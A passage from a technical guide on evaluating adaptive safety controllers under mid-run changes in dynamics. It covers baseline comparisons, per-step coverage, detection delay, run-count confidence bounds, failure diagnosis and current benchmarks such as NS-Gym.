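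Finally, some test regimes should be new to the controller. Tomashevskiy separately tested constant contexts, changes that resembled those in training, and changes left out of training. For a model bank, the tester should include values between two candidates and values outside the candidates' range. If the bank has models for ice and dry road, the friction of gravel lies between them, but a motor that runs backwards may lie outside the bank.

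### Choosing the comparisons

A violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing how other controllers would have done in the same runs. At least four comparisons are useful.

| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Oracle that receives the true context | How many failures would remain if the controller knew the context |
| Fixed model | Whether the change is dangerous enough to require adaptation |
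| Best-fit estimate | Whether keeping several regimes improves on a single guess |
| Worst case over all regimes | How much speed or task completion adaptation gains |

Zhang and colleagues use the oracle to divide a controller's advantage into two parts:

advantage over baseline = (oracle − baseline) − (oracle − controller)

The first bracket is the gain available from knowing the context, and the second is the part of that gain lost to imperfect inference. For BAPR's simulated runner, these were 1,134.9 and 124.9 points of return, which leaves an advantage of 1,009.9 (the 0.1 discrepancy is due to rounding). If the first bracket is near zero, a better estimator can't help much, and the designer should improve the policy instead.

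An oracle receives perfect information but may use it badly, as the oracle in the two-arm study may have done when it changed strategy abruptly, so it isn't necessarily the best possible controller. The report of a test should also state which kind of oracle it used, because some receive the true context at every step, while others receive only the times when it changed.

Every method should have the same equations and range of parameters, so that all of them can represent the same changes. The quadrotor test by AL-Sunni and colleagues didn't meet this condition, because the rival adaptive filters had no payload parameter. The tester should also use the same starting points, noise and change times for every method, to compare them run by run.

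### What to report

| Measure | How to compute it | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in the transition window | Share of runs with at least one violation, compared with runs without a change | Failures that an overall average hides |
| Coverage after the change | At each step after the change, the share of runs in which the true outcome lies within the predicted bound | Margins that still reflect the old regime |
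| Delay | Median, slowest 5% and number of changes never recognised, together with the false-alarm rate | A few very late detections |
| Clearance | Smallest distance to a safety limit in each run | Near misses |
| Infeasible steps | Steps at which no command passed the filter, and what the fallback did | Failures caused by the solver or the fallback |
| Task completion | Share of runs that met the change and then finished the task | Safety achieved by doing nothing |

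The tester should calculate coverage separately for each step after a transition, because overall coverage can meet its target even if every miss comes right after a transition.

Delays need similar care, since a median can leave out the worst cases. In a further test with a simulated two-joint arm, Zhang and colleagues changed both which motor each command reached and the command's direction. BAPR recognised 223 of 225 switches, with a median delay of 12 steps. That median excludes the other two switches, after which BAPR never found the right mode. A safety engineer would want to examine those two first.

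A tester should also count how many runs reached a change. The wind in the quadrotor test reversed when the vehicle crossed certain lines on its way down. Under the filter with fixed worst-case bounds, the vehicle left the arena before reaching any of those lines, so that filter's perfect safety record includes no reversals.

### How many runs are enough

If each run has a probability p of a violation, the chance that n independent runs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

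p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The quadrotor flew from 26 starting points without a collision. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 10.9%, or about one run in nine. At that rate, 1,000 cars that each met ten patches of ice in a winter would fail 1,090 times.

| Runs without a violation | Highest plausible violation rate |
|---|---|
| 26 | 10.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
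| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single violation raises the requirement. To support a rate of at most 1%, a tester needs 473 runs if one of them fails.

The runs must be independent of each other, and steps within one run are not independent. An hour of driving contains 36,000 friction readings, but only 144 transitions if the surface changes every 250 readings. Similarly, 1,000 episodes with one policy are weak evidence of what another round of training would produce. Zhang and colleagues tested ten policies on three sequences of changes each. They averaged the three results for each policy, so their sample size was ten, not 30.

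The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Runs near the safety boundary produce failures sooner, but they don't show how often the controller would fail on ordinary roads. To estimate the rate on ordinary roads, a designer has to know how often each kind of change occurs there.

Comparing two methods by failure rate takes more runs than it may seem from the percentages. In the 26 quadrotor runs, the robust adaptive filter failed three times and LBA-CBF never failed. If the two were equally safe and only one failed in each of those three runs, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that the robust adaptive filter would fail all three times. Clearance can separate methods with fewer runs because every run provides a distance, even without a crash.

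### From symptoms to causes

When a controller fails a transition test, the pattern of failures often suggests where to look.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy overall, but violations cluster after changes | The estimator holds on to old data | Shorten the look-back window or raise the hazard rate |
| The delay grows with the length of the old regime | The estimator has no way to forget | Repeat the change after a short and a long regime |
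| The estimate stays wrong until the machine brakes or turns | Ordinary commands reveal too little | Compare the evidence per reading with and without a safe probe |
| The estimate passes through values that no regime has | The estimator averages across regimes | Store a separate probability for each regime |
| The controller detects the change quickly but still crashes | The policy or the fallback responds badly | Give the controller the true context |
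| The oracle crashes too | The machine was already unable to stop, or the policy is poor | Repeat the change earlier or at a lower speed |
| Crashes follow steps at which no command passed the filter | The constraints conflict, or the fallback is unsafe | Log the retained regimes and test the fallback separately |
| Coverage is correct overall but low after changes | The margin reflects errors from the old regime | Calculate coverage for each step after the change |
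| No violations, but few completed tasks | The filter keeps too many regimes or its margins are too wide | Compare it with the worst-case filter |
| Failures only in regimes that training left out | The bank or the training data is too narrow | Add a candidate close to the failed regime |
| Good results with some training seeds and poor ones with others | Training is unstable | Compare the oracle's results for each seed |

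The same symptom can have different causes. A late alarm, for example, may come from a long window or from a lack of evidence, and shortening the window helps only in the first case. The tester should therefore change one thing at a time and repeat the same runs after each change.

### What current benchmarks offer

Benchmarks for safety are often separate from benchmarks for changing conditions. For example, the survey by Run and Ding cites Safety Gymnasium for safe reinforcement learning and NS-Gym for decision processes that change over time.

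*NS-Gym* (2025) describes an open-source framework whose experiments include a single change, with or without notice to the agent. Comparing the two versions shows how much of the performance loss comes from not knowing about the change. The framework also measures the size of a change independently of any agent's performance. In the grid world CliffWalking, for example, three changes score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Testers can use this measure to vary the size of a change systematically, although grid worlds and a simple pendulum are much simpler than a car or a quadrotor.

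*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) introduces damaged versions of two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, and adds safety constraints to Continual World, an existing benchmark for agents that keep learning. The paper describes each condition as a stationary problem with its own dynamics, rewards and costs. A test of transitions should damage the robot during an episode, because if the robot is already damaged when the episode starts, its dynamics don't change while it is moving.

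A task can be called "non-stationary" even when its dynamics stay fixed. In Forked RiverSwim, a navigation task used in *DARLING* (2026), the rewards at the ends of two branches drift while the effects of the agent's actions stay the same. This tests whether an agent detects that its goal has changed, but not whether it can still stop or steer when its actions have new effects.

Researchers built many of the tests with mid-run changes, such as the quadrotor course and the runner with reversed motors, for their own methods. Each test therefore has its own baselines, change times and definition of failure, which makes results hard to compare across papers.

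A tester can add changes in dynamics to an existing simulator fairly easily, as Zhang and colleagues did with a software wrapper around Brax. The wrapper needs a schedule of changes for each run, and that schedule has to be the same for every method. It also has to record the true context for scoring but keep it out of the controller's inputs.
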